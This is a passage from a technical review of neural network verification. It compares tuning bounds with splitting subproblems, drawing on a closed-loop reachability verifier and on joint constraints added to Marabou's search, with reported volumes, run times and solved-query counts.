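*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) studies tuning and splitting in separate experiments. Its verifier, CLIPPER, handles neural networks that control a physical system over many time steps. It computes a box containing every state the system can reach, so a smaller box means tighter bounds. In a test on a simple vehicle, three methods of bounding the vehicle's motion were each tuned for 50 gradient steps, without splitting. The two methods that broke the equations of motion into elementary functions gave a volume about 3.3 times smaller than CLIPPER's own method, but took 88 seconds instead of 12.

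In the other experiment, Akinwande and colleagues fixed the number of subproblems at 96 and varied where they split. Splitting the system's later states as well as its initial state made the final volume 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller and took 15% to 25% longer. Since one experiment has no splits and the other doesn't vary the tuning, they don't show how many gradient steps could replace one split.

Shmuel and Katz come closest to testing whether better bounds reduce later splitting. They kept Marabou's search the same and changed only the bounds it computes beforehand. On a network with leaky ReLU and sigmoid neurons, their joint constraints raised the number of solved queries from 18 to 27 out of 36, with a limit of nearly four hours per query. The average time per solved query rose only from 19 to 22 seconds, even though the larger set probably includes harder queries.

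Extra work before splitting helped only up to a point. When joint constraints were generated for nearly all neurons instead of a selected few, the count on this network fell back to 18. On another network, with ReLU, products and softmax, using the full set of constraints instead of the selected few raised the number of solved queries from 29 to all 36, but it also raised the average time from 54 seconds to 6,485. These results don't settle the question for sigmoid and tanh, because joint constraints are not the same as tuned lines and the sigmoid network also has leaky ReLU neurons to split. They do suggest that a fixed amount of time is best spent tightening some bounds before splitting, rather than splitting immediately or tightening every bound first.
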